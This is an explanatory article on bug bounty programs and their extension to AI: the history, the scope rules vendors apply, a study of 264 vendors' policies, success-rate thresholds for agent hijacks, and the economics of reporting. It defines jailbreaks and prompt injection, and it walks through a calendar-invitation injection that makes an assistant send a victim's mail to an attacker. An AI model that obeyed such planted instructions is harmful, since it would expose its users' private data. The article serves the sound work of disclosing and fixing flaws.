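# Bug bounties and outside reporting of flaws in AI systems

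## How software bug bounties work and how the idea reached AI

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws in its products. Software companies have run bug bounties since the 1990s, mainly to learn of security bugs before criminals use them, and AI companies took up the practice in the 2020s. The vocabulary comes from computer security. A *finder* is a person or group outside the company who discovers a flaw and may report it. The *vendor* is the company that develops or deploys the system. *Flaw* is the broadest term and covers any condition or behavior that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a security property, such as the secrecy of data. An *incident* is an event in which harm or a policy violation has occurred, so a system can have a flaw for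 years without an incident.

Bug bounties developed to deal with leaks and break-ins, and their rules still fit those problems best. Any software company would know how to handle a report that a chatbot shows one user's conversations to another, but security teams had little practice with flaws such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison.

### One bug from discovery to payment

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop numbers its invoices and includes the number in the web address. A customer changes 1041 to 1040 and sees a stranger's name, address and purchases, because the server checks that she has logged in but not that the invoice is hers.

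Before going further, she looks for the shop's rules on reporting. The *scope* lists the products and kinds of flaw for which the program accepts or pays for reports. The rules may also contain a *safe harbor*, the vendor's promise not to sue a finder or suspend her account if she follows them. To stay within the rules, she opens a second account and reads its invoice from the first, which shows that the flaw exists without exposing more strangers' data.

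She then sends the shop a private report with the steps to reproduce the flaw, what she saw, and what an attacker could do with it. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes only after the vendor fixes the flaw or a deadline passes.

Someone at the shop, or at a firm it has hired, *triages* the report by checking whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. The triager repeats the finder's steps. If someone else has already reported the same bug, her report is a *duplicate* and normally earns nothing, however long she worked on it. If the bug is new, the triager rates its severity. The Zero Day Initiative's *Program Benefits*, a page by a program that buys vulnerabilities in many companies' products, gives examples of what such a rating can consider, including how widely customers use the product, how much control an attacker gains, whether the flaw exists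 in the default settings, and whether the victim has to be tricked into clicking something. The invoice bug would rate high because any customer can read every other customer's data without the victims doing anything.

The shop's engineers add the missing check. Because the shop runs its own server, the fix protects everyone at once, whereas a patch for installed software protects only the users who install it. The shop pays a reward based on the bug's severity, and then the shop or the finder publishes an account of the bug, usually naming her if she wants. The order of these last steps varies. The Zero Day Initiative pays once it has validated a bug and the finder has accepted its offer, before the vendor has heard about the bug.

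Someone who reports a bug through a bounty program gets money, public credit and some protection from a lawsuit. The vendor learns of the bug while it is still secret and has time to fix it. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, say this arrangement grew out of an antagonistic relationship between vendors and outside researchers. They say it has made systems more secure and companies more trusted, but they give no figures for either claim.

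A vendor that receives a private report may be tempted to do nothing, so programs set deadlines. Under the Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, if the vendor does not acknowledge the first message within five business days, the program tries again. After five more it may go through an intermediary, and fifteen business days after the first contact it may publish. A vendor that does answer has 120 days to produce a fix. If it misses that deadline without a reasonable explanation, the program publishes a limited advisory that includes advice on how users can protect themselves. Vendors whose earlier patch failed get 30 to 90 days, depending on the danger. The program also promises that a vendor's reluctance to deal with a bug will never be a reason to keep it quiet.

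### Other places to take the same bug

A *vulnerability disclosure program* provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws. A *bug bounty* is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. The reporting process can be the same in both, so the difference matters most to people who find flaws for a living.

In a penetration test, the vendor hires a particular team, agrees with it on targets and dates, and pays for its time even if it finds nothing. Under a bounty, the vendor pays only for results, so the finders risk working for nothing. Many more people look for flaws, for as long as the program stays open, but the vendor cannot tell them where to look or know how thoroughly they searched. Many companies use both, and some also run invitation-only bounties, which fall between the two.

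The finder could also sell to an exploit broker. Brokers resell vulnerabilities to customers who want to use them, such as government agencies and spyware companies. They have paid more than $1 million for some bugs, but an invoice bug in a small shop would not interest them. Customers want the vendor not to know about the bug, because the exploit loses most of its value once a patch exists. A sale therefore leaves every user of the product exposed, when a report to the vendor would have protected them.

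The Zero Day Initiative also buys bugs from finders, but it passes them on to the vendor. According to the program's *About Us*, buying a bug lets its owner, the security company Trend Micro, build filters against the attack and give them to its own customers before the vendor's patch comes out. A finder who turns down the program's offer keeps the information and may take it elsewhere.

### From Netscape to the Pentagon

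Netscape, the maker of the most popular early web browser, announced its "Bugs Bounty" on October 10, 1995, for the test version of Navigator 2.0. Alice de 'nonymous's *Bugs Bounty* (1995), a sarcastic post to the cypherpunks mailing list, records the rules. Netscape would pay $1,000 for a security bug if nobody had found it before, Netscape could reproduce it, and it was severe "as defined by Netscape". Lesser security bugs earned an item from the company store. Finders of other severe bugs entered a drawing for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. All entries became Netscape's property, and the company did not guarantee an answer to every question. *Bugs Bounty* values the top prize at about sixteen and a half Netscape shares.

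The company saw it as a way to use "the intelligence of all the people out there on the Internet," a spokeswoman said in The Spokesman-Review's *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. Those rules already covered most of what later programs use, including scope, duplicate reports, reproduction of the bug and a severity rating by the party that pays.

Others followed slowly. In August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which develops the Firefox browser, offered $500 for each critical security bug, again with its own staff as judges. A Linux company and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth provided the initial funding, according to Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004). The Zero Day Initiative, which began in 2005, acted as a middleman, so finders no longer depended on the vendor's goodwill or on the vendor having a program. It now reports more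 than 19,000 contributing researchers.

Google started its own bounty program for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, on January 28, 2010, announcing it in the Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010). Outsiders had already reported some of Chromium's most interesting security bugs without being offered money. Google copied Mozilla's $500 base reward, and a panel could raise it to $1,337 (hacker slang for "elite", written in digits) for particularly severe or clever bugs, as Tom's Hardware's *Google Paying Up to $1337 for Chrome Bugs* reported.

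Microsoft resisted paying bug bounties until June 2013. In *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013), it offered up to $11,000 for critical vulnerabilities found in the first 30 days of the Internet Explorer 11 preview, so that it could fix them before the finished browser reached most users. To get help against whole classes of attack rather than single bugs, it also offered up to $50,000 for a defensive idea submitted with a qualifying way around Microsoft's existing protections.

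By then vendors no longer had to build all this themselves. Platforms such as HackerOne, the largest, and Bugcrowd run programs for vendors, who set the rewards. Much of the platforms' work is sorting reports, because anyone can submit one and most are worthless; estimates for HackerOne have put the invalid share at 50 to 70 percent. In March 2016 the US Department of Defense announced Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty, which invited outsiders to attack the department's websites. HackerOne organized it, and Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's first bounty program, helped set it up. The Pentagon's example made it harder for ordinary companies to dismiss bug bounties as reckless.

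### The idea reaches AI

A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which came out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, included a short passage on bounties for AI exploits. The passage consisted entirely of questions: whether existing bounties could extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer their own, and whether a government or charity could pay where no vendor would, for instance for free machine-learning software developed at a university. The neighboring passage on disclosure raised the harder questions of what the equivalent of a patch is for an AI system and whether everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, in which case telling the vendor privately might serve no purpose.

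Two years later, a group of 59 authors turned this into a recommendation that AI developers pilot bounties for bias and safety. They complained that outsiders had too little incentive and no formal process for reporting such problems, and so took them to social media and the press. They thought security practice would need adapting, and that a pilot would have to settle how much to pay for reports of harms of different severity, how to judge submissions and how to avoid rewarding the wrong work. They also departed from software custom by arguing that a company might sensibly pay for a report it could not act on, because an accurate description of a weakness is useful to the people who rely on the system. Avin and colleagues repeated the case for such bounties in the journal *Science* in December 2021, by which time Twitter had tried one for bias.

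The question became more pressing with chatbots, whose makers train them to refuse certain requests. Users soon found ways around the refusals. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce content its safeguards are meant to block. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them.

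OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its bug bounty on April 11, 2023. The program resembled an ordinary software bounty. OpenAI (2023) announced that Bugcrowd would handle submissions and payments, and that rewards would range from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. On the first day, the program rewarded 14 vulnerabilities, with an average payout of $1,287.50, according to SC Media.

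OpenAI's bug bounty program put "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" strictly out of scope, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* lists examples of excluded issues, starting with jailbreaks, followed by getting the model to say bad things or to tell the user how to do bad things. A prompt that got ChatGPT to write malicious code would therefore earn nothing. The one exception was a prompt with a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service, which might include one that broke into OpenAI's own servers.

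OpenAI's stated reason was that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often call for substantial research. It asked people who found such issues to report them through a separate form, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. OpenAI evidently wanted the reports but doubted that it could price and close them one at a time, as the invoice bug allows. That doubt is reasonable, but it does not rebut the 2020 argument that a report can be worth paying for without a ready fix. OpenAI's later *Safety Bug Bounty*, which covers harms beyond ordinary security, still excludes jailbreaks.

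OpenAI's 2023 rules also barred finders from publishing what they had submitted. Moussouris, by then head of her own consultancy, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted". She said that the best researchers refuse such terms when pay is not guaranteed, and that the public should hear of any problem OpenAI chose not to fix. OpenAI declined to comment to TechTarget. The ban applied even if OpenAI refused to fix a bug, whereas the Zero Day Initiative's policy treats a vendor's refusal as a reason to publish.

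### What software practice takes for granted

The invoice bug is easy to handle partly because it is repeatable. The triager types in the same number and sees the same page. Netscape made reproduction a condition of payment in 1995. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the triager's attempt at a prompt that worked for the finder. Someone then has to decide how often a prompt must work for the result to count as a flaw.

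The bug also has one owner, the shop, which runs the server, receives the report and can change the code. An AI product, however, may combine one company's model with another company's application and a third party's data, and the same jailbreak may work on models from competing vendors. Someone who reports a flaw to one of these companies may therefore not reach the one that can fix it.

The invoice flaw is also easier to patch than a flaw in a model. One added check closes the hole for every invoice number, and the triager can confirm that it worked. If a vendor trains a model to refuse the wording in a report, a paraphrase may still get through, or the model may start refusing harmless questions as well.

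Finally, the finder and the vendor usually agree on what counts as a software bug, since no shop means to show its customers each other's invoices. The 1995 post described an exception. It asked whether "server push", a documented Netscape feature that let a website keep sending new data to a browser without the user asking, would qualify for Netscape's bounty. Netscape presented the feature as an advance, but the post argued that a browser that accepts whatever a strange server sends it is insecure by design. Such disputes were marginal for browsers but are harder to avoid with a general-purpose chatbot, which is meant to answer almost anything people type. A nursing student may need an explanation of how a toxin acts on the body, while the chatbot's maker may not want it to give the same explanation to the next user.

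## Which AI flaws a company will accept

Vendors almost always accept a report of a flaw like the invoice bug. Whether they accept a report of an AI flaw depends on the vendor, and often on how the finder describes it. They generally accept flaws that let an attacker reach someone else's data or account, but are much less willing to accept reports about the text a model gives to the person using it.

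The two groups are usually called security and safety. A security flaw lets an attacker get past a protection around data, an account or a system. A safety flaw lets the system cause harm without anyone breaking into anything, as when a chatbot explains how to make a poison. Prompt injection has features of both, because the attacker exploits the way a model responds to text but the result may be an ordinary theft of email.

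### The policies of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined what AI vendors tell finders about which flaws they accept. Its sample of 264 vendors came from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, with each company counted once. The sample includes makers of models, generative AI apps, coding assistants and platforms for training models, but not companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. To find each vendor's policy on reporting flaws, the researchers checked bounty platforms, search engines, the vendor's own site and its security.txt file, a standard file that lists contacts for finders.

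The researchers found 168 policies and used each policy's headings to divide it into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, testing rules and rewards. They then searched the policies for AI terms. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 short passages and labeled each by its function, such as excluding a kind of flaw or giving a reason. Two researchers independently labeled the same 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One researcher labeled the rest.

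The other 96 vendors, 36% of the sample, had no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but someone who found a flaw would have the same trouble locating them. About 40% of vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure program, and 21 vendors offered only a contact address. The 48 vendors that mentioned AI make up 18% of the sample. Model providers did much better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

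Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These tell finders what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain with examples what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, simply add AI products or attack names to their existing lists. The remaining eight send AI reports to a separate, unpaid form or address, as OpenAI did at the time.
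- **Silent (115 vendors).** These have a channel but no rules about AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's own form offers AI categories, so a finder can file a report without knowing whether it is in scope.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** The name is a little misleading, because 96 of these are the vendors with no channel. Only seven explicitly turn AI reports away, and one of those, the bank Nubank, calls its exclusion temporary.

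Outright refusal is therefore rare. A finder is far more likely to meet a vendor whose position she cannot discover.

When policies do take a position, whether they accept a flaw depends greatly on what kind it is. The table shows how many policies accept or exclude some of the kinds that Piao and colleagues counted. It gives counts rather than percentages because some of the paper's percentages differ from one passage to another.

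| Kind of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

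These numbers are small. Only 11 policies from the 264 vendors mention jailbreaks, and a vendor that welcomes jailbreak reports may see no need to say so. The category of harmful and insecure output combines offensive text with output that another program might run as code, which probably explains part of the even split.

Companies almost always accept flaws that their policies define by what the attacker gains. They vary in whether they accept flaws defined by technique, and they usually exclude flaws defined by the bad content a model produces. A finder who has used prompt injection to read another customer's files should therefore mention the access to those files in the title of her report.

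The study's evidence ends in August 2025, and policies are changing fast. The researchers found 205 AI-related policy changes since 2018, when Tripadvisor, the first vendor in the sample to mention AI, excluded it. Google moved AI reports from its product abuse program to a dedicated one in 2025, and OpenAI added a paid safety program in March 2026.

### Policies compared with incidents

Piao and colleagues also asked whether vendors ask for reports of the problems that actually occur. They took 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and matched about 320 of them to 47 of the vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Only about 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give a lot of attention to model theft and to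 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. These two problems make up less than 10% of the incidents.

That comparison shows a difference in emphasis, but it does not show that vendors are buying the wrong reports. The database relies on the press and on volunteers, so it is likely to include an embarrassing chatbot answer but not a leak that a vendor quietly repairs. If a bounty works, the flaws it covers should also lead to fewer incidents. Vendors pay bounties to learn something new, and they may learn nothing from the hundredth false news story a chatbot produces, even though it counts as an incident. Piao and colleagues do not ask vendors to pay for such reports, but they recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through a dedicated reporting channel and by monitoring use.

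The study also finds that vendors were slow to accept reports of AI flaws. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but the first policies in the sample to accept reports of such attacks, Google's and Microsoft's, date from 2023. The study reports a much shorter delay for prompt injection, but that finding relies on a policy by Asana, a maker of project-management software, that the paper dates to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates are doubtful, because the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022.

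### Vendors' reasons for saying no

Vendors most often exclude an AI flaw because it has no demonstrable effect on security, a reason eight of them give. Amazon excludes hallucinations on this ground and regards them as a matter of responsible use. The rule is sensible for a security program, since people who investigate leaks are not qualified to judge whether a medical answer is dangerous. But it only establishes that the report belongs with another team. A hiring tool can deprive people of jobs even when its servers are secure. OpenAI (2026) accepted this point when it opened its Safety Bug Bounty to abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes the test as "design or implementation issues leading to material harm." The company's safety and security teams can pass reports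 to each other, so a finder who picks the wrong program does not have to start again.

Seven vendors exclude some flaws on the grounds that the model is behaving as expected. The travel company Skyscanner calls some of these issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". But expected behavior isn't always acceptable. Engineers expect today's models to follow planted instructions some of the time, yet most policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it. The argument is stronger when a report tells the vendor nothing new. Every vendor knows that chatbots invent facts, so a report of one more invented fact is close to a duplicate. A report that a model invents drug doses whenever the user writes in a particular language would be different, because the vendor may not know that and could act on it.

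Four vendors call the risk low. GitHub, for example, accepts it to make its product more usable. These judgments may well be right, but outsiders can't check them unless the vendors explain how they measured the risk.

One other vendor shares OpenAI's objection that it cannot fix such flaws directly. A vendor that cannot repair a model can often still protect people from it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often part of a useful feature that should stay available but needs protection against large-scale exploitation. A vendor might limit how many requests an account can send, filter out a known attack, or make an AI assistant ask before it sends an email. These measures leave the underlying weakness in place, but vendors already settle for them against prompt injection, so the lack of a complete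 fix cannot by itself disqualify a jailbreak. It is a better reason to limit payment, because a vendor that paid for every rewording of the same jailbreak could spend a great deal without making its model any safer.

Google also objects that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. A user who coaxes a chatbot into insulting her has harmed nobody else, and web security programs have long ignored attacks that people can carry out only against themselves. The objection fails when the output is useful outside the conversation. For example, someone who extracts instructions for a poison would probably use it on someone else.

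A second test, whether the harm was already possible without the AI, deals with many of these cases. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, including answering harmful questions when anyone could find the answers online. OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks that produce information easily found with a search engine. Neither test covers dangerous help that is hard to get elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with some of it in separate programs for universal jailbreaks, which finders must apply to enter.

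Finally, five vendors exclude flaws that do not reproduce reliably. This is the most practical of the objections, and OpenAI specifies a number for how reliably a flaw must reproduce.

### How often a flaw has to work

OpenAI's safety program accepts reports of hijacked AI agents, which are systems that browse the web, read mail or take other actions for a user. To qualify, the attacker's text must take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. This threshold applies only to hijacks. For harmful agent actions outside the program's listed categories, OpenAI asks for evidence of plausible and material harm.

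*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the threshold is far too high because some flaws can do great damage even if they work only once. Its example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. OpenAI's program excludes jailbreaks whatever their success rate, so the example doesn't apply to the threshold, but the objection still has force against the rule for hijacks.

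Suppose a planted instruction works in 2% of tries, and that the tries are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. Each try fails with probability 0.98. All of 100 tries fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The attacker also does not need to keep targeting the same victim. If she sends her text to 10,000 people whose agents all read it, she can expect about 200 successes. Few companies would ignore 200 stolen mailboxes, but OpenAI's threshold would exclude this attack.

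Real attempts are seldom fully independent. An agent that ignores the text in one person's mailbox may ignore it there every time, so repeating the attempt is less likely to help. The vendor may also notice the first few attempts and block the rest. So 87% is too high for many real attacks, but a low success rate per attempt is still poor evidence that a flaw is harmless.

The reply to the objection is that a hijack that rarely works is hard to confirm and hard to show fixed. If a hijack works half the time, a triager who tries it ten times will almost certainly see it. If it works 2% of the time, she will see nothing in ten runs about 82% of the time and conclude that a true report is false. She would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Engineers have the same problem when they test a fix. Five clean runs are decent evidence that they have stopped a 50% hijack, since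 an unrepaired one would pass that test only about 3% of the time. For a 2% hijack, they would need about 170 clean runs to be as sure.

For its security bounty, OpenAI similarly says that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and judge its effect, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). People who screen reports also have to guard against flukes and made-up flaws. Markovic writes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) that invalid AI-generated reports have already led Google to stop accepting some submissions to its open-source bounty.

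All this is a good reason to demand evidence, but a weaker reason to demand a 50% success rate. A finder could use a script to run her attack 500 times, then submit the script with a log of ten successes. The vendor could repeat the test overnight with little staff time. OpenAI's detailed terms, as the forum post quotes them, allow high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the finder can show that hers didn't succeed by chance. The announcement makes no such exception for hijacks, so a finder whose attack works one time in five cannot tell which text applies to her.

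She also cannot tell from the announcement how many runs to do, which matters near the threshold. A hijack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten runs. It would make more sense to weigh the success rate together with the harm and the number of possible victims. A 2% chance of losing a mailbox to an email that anyone can send is worse than a 60% chance of a wrong calendar entry.

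### Whether AI flaws need their own rules

Some security specialists would say that none of this calls for new rules. If a flaw exposes a customer's data, the vendor should want to know about it, whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt injection. Ordinary bounty programs already judge many flaws by their result. Google's general reward program, for example, does not normally count running code on certain isolated web domains as a bug, but it does if the finder demonstrates an effect on sensitive user data.

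Piao and colleagues offer some support for this view. Their strongest evidence is that policies consistently accept AI flaws defined by a broken security property. Of the 33 bounties in their sample with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 use the same price list for those flaws as for others. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy does not mention AI. On this view, the new thing about AI is what people expect of it, such as refusing to help with an abusive letter, which they don't expect of a spell-checker.

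The researchers suggest that most vendors take this view, because 82% have no AI-specific rules. They infer too much from the absence of rules. The 82% include the 96 vendors with no reporting channel, and a young company that has never written a policy has not taken a position on the nature of AI flaws.

The vendors with the most experience handling reports of AI flaws have been writing new rules for them. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says its move to a dedicated AI program came with clearer rules for researchers. General security rules do not specify how often a prompt must work for a report to qualify, or whether a changed answer counts as an effect. They also assume that whoever receives a report can get the flaw repaired. Piao and colleagues suggest that ordinary bugs may go to software engineers and AI flaws to data scientists,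 whose only fix may be to retrain the model.

Each view is right about a different part of the problem. Existing rules are enough to establish that stealing a mailbox matters, whatever the method, but they give the finder little help in proving a theft that succeeds only sometimes. They offer almost no help with harm that involves no break-in. A vendor may reasonably decline to pay for flaws of that kind, but it can list them as excluded and give an address for reporting them. Piao and colleagues hesitate to recommend that vendors state their position on AI if they haven't already, and want a study of vendors first. That seems too cautious, because adding a sentence to a policy takes the vendor very little effort and may save a finder a week's work.

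### Four reports under current rules

Suppose an attacker sends someone a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in the description. When the victim asks her AI assistant what she has on today, it reads the invitation, searches her mail and sends some of it to the attacker. This attack is in scope at OpenAI if it works at least half the time. Google's AI program covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, according to SecurityWeek, and heise online's *Google* notes that Google's examples include a manipulated calendar entry. At Anthropic, the finder would do best to report it to the ordinary security bounty and emphasize the stolen mail, because the jailbreak program is for finding ways to make a model answer a fixed set of dangerous biological questions.

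A report of a rude answer is the easiest for a company to reject. OpenAI lists rude language as an example of what it does not want. Google does not pay for content that merely violates its policies or makes its Gemini chatbot look stupid. A rude answer does not qualify for Anthropic's jailbreak program either. Excluding these reports is reasonable in most cases, because the user can close the window and the company can collect such complaints more cheaply through a feedback button.

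The third finder is a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and gets a convincing citation to a case that never existed. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's AI program does not cover hallucinations. At Anthropic, the false citation counts as neither a break-in nor a jailbreak. OpenAI, however, may accept unlisted flaws, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The harm is easy to show if a court fines the lawyer, but the second condition is harder to meet because correcting one false citation does not prevent others.

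Whether a company accepts a false statement as a flaw could depend on the product. If a company sells a legal research tool and promises that every citation is real, an invented case breaks its stated policy, and the company can add a step that looks up each citation before the lawyer sees it. The invented case would then be a valid bug to report under that company's rules rather than the model maker's.

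A biased hiring score is the hardest of the four cases. An employer uses a model to rate job applications, and a finder submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Applications with names common in one ethnic group consistently score lower. Her result is far easier to reproduce than most hijacks, and the harm is serious, but no attacker is involved and nobody's data has leaked. Google's listed categories do not include this flaw, although the company keeps some discretion over other abuse issues. Anthropic invites reports on the safety of its models, so she may be able to report her findings there, but its jailbreak program would not pay for them.

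OpenAI's case-by-case clause also fits her report badly. It refers to harm to users, but the user here is the employer, and the people harmed are applicants who may never learn that a model scored them. The employer also controls the most obvious remedy, hiding names from the model, which may not work if schools or addresses reveal the same information. A few vendors accept reports of bias, and Skyscanner gives finders a sample query for testing it. Under most other vendors' rules, a finder with excellent evidence of discrimination has a weaker claim than someone whose calendar trick works half the time.

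## When reporting is worth a finder's while

A finder with good evidence of a biased hiring score may never send it in, because reporting takes work and she may expect nothing for it. A simple formula describes her choice. Reporting a flaw is worth roughly

q·R + V − C − L

to the person who finds it. R is the reward. The vendor pays it only if the flaw is in scope, the report is the first, and the triager accepts it, and q is the chance of all that. V is what she gains in reputation and access, such as an invitation to a private program. C is the cost of finding the flaw and writing it up, mostly in hours. L is the loss she should expect from a lawsuit or a suspended account, counting both how likely it is and how much it would hurt.

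Every condition has to hold, so q can be low even when each condition is likely. A finder who puts the chance that her report is in scope at 70%, that it is the first at 70% and that it will be accepted at 80% has a q of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.4.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the reward is $5,000, q is 0.4, V is worth $500 to the finder and L is $100. She spends 40 hours, which she values at $50 each, so C is $2,000. Reporting is then worth

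0.4 × $5,000 + $500 − $2,000 − $100 = $400.

The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Term | Starting value | Range tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 | −$1,100 to $2,400 |
| R | $5,000 | $2,500 to $10,000 | −$600 to $2,400 |
| C | $2,000 | $4,000 to $1,000 | −$1,600 to $1,400 |
| V | $500 | $0 to $1,500 | −$100 to $1,400 |
| L | $100 | $1,000 to $0 | −$500 to $500 |

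Within these ranges, q affects the result most. With other ranges, the reward or the cost could have the largest effect, since a 10% change in any of the three changes the result by the same $200. But q is harder for the finder to estimate. She can work out her cost from her own hours and look up the reward in the vendor's price list, while q depends on the vendor's judgment and on whether someone else has already reported the flaw.

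The example also assumes that she finds something. If she spends 35 of the 40 hours searching and five writing up what she finds, and half of her searches turn up nothing, she loses an average of $675 per search.

Once she has found a flaw, she can't recover the 35 hours, so her only remaining cost is the $250 of writing. Reporting is now worth $2,150 to her. Even with no chance of payment, it would be worth $150 because of the reputation she would gain. A low q therefore does more to discourage searching than to discourage reporting flaws already found.

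Legal risk can stop a report at the last step. In the example, she would keep quiet only if L exceeded $2,250, and a finder could easily fear losing that much in a single lawsuit. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 leading finders on the HackerOne platform. Nearly a quarter had withheld a vulnerability for fear of liability because the company had no disclosure policy.

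Staying silent is worth zero, so it is the best choice only when every other option has a negative value. Publishing at once forfeits the reward but may bring more attention. If that attention is worth $1,500, writing the post takes $100 of her time and the expected legal trouble is $500, publishing is worth $900. Selling the flaw might offer a 2% chance of a $50,000 deal, which is worth $1,000 on average. Subtracting $250 for developing the exploit and $500 for the risk leaves $250. Reporting is worth comfortably more than any of these here, and under coordinated disclosure she may still get much of the attention later.

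This calculation leaves out conscience. Many finders would not sell to a spyware company at any price, and some report flaws for free because they want to protect users.

### Only the first report pays

If n equally good people look for the same bug and only the first report earns money, each has a 1/n chance of the reward. With a $5,000 reward and ten searchers, each can expect $500. If a search takes $500 worth of time, the ten just break even on average, and an eleventh would stay away. Together the ten spend $5,000 worth of time, as much as the whole reward, and nine of them earn nothing.

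If ten people report the same flaw and the vendor pays only the first, it gets ten searches for the price of one, so it has little financial reason to change this. It could pay something for duplicates, but a finder could then have nine friends submit her report too.

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, work out what such a race does to effort. In their model, n expert finders and m attackers look for the same severe bug. Each finder chooses how hard to search, and the cost rises with the square of her effort. When everyone has settled on the best response to everyone else, a finder's effort is

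K(r + p) / ((n + m)c),

where K is the chance that the released product still contains a severe bug, r is the reputation from finding it, p is the bounty and c measures how hard such bugs are to find. Doubling the number of searchers halves the effort of each.

With no attackers, the finders' combined effort is therefore K(r + p)/c regardless of how many finders there are, so each one searches less as more join. When there are attackers, extra finders increase the combined effort. For example, if ten finders face ten attackers and ten more finders join, the finders' combined effort rises by a third. The model implies that invitation-only programs should invite fewer experts than the expected number of attackers.

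The model treats all experts as interchangeable, but real finders aren't. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that the number of bugs grew with the number of participants raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many finders went with about 2.1 times as many bugs. They explain this by differences in people's skills and habits, which lead each newcomer to try things that nobody else has tried. Programs with plenty of easy bugs may also attract more people, which would produce the same pattern. Both explanations are probably right, with finders duplicating each other's work on obvious bugs but finding different obscure ones.

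The time a vendor takes to fix a bug also affects q. Others can rediscover the bug until it is fixed, and the median resolution time in Sridhar and Ng's data is 52 days. Anyone who finds the bug during that time is paid nothing, and she usually can't find out beforehand that someone has already reported it. A vendor could spare finders this wasted work by publishing its list of open bugs, but attackers could read the list too.

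### What finders earn

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's program paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or about $1,160 each. Firefox's paid about $570,000 for 190, or about $3,000 each. These reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome patched and announced in that period, and 24% of Firefox's. According to SecurityWeek's account of the study, bounties could be from two to hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring security researchers.

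Bounty work typically did not pay like a full-time job, and most people who earned anything were paid only once. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reports that the seven most productive finders in a set of Facebook data averaged $34,255 a year, and the six most productive in a HackerOne set averaged $16,544. These figures are old and leave out what the same people earned elsewhere, but they suggest why bounties are cheap for a vendor, which pays nothing for much of the searching.

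Chrome offered low expected payouts with a chance of a very large one, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. A finder who needs dependable income would prefer Firefox's fixed payment even if the average payout were the same.

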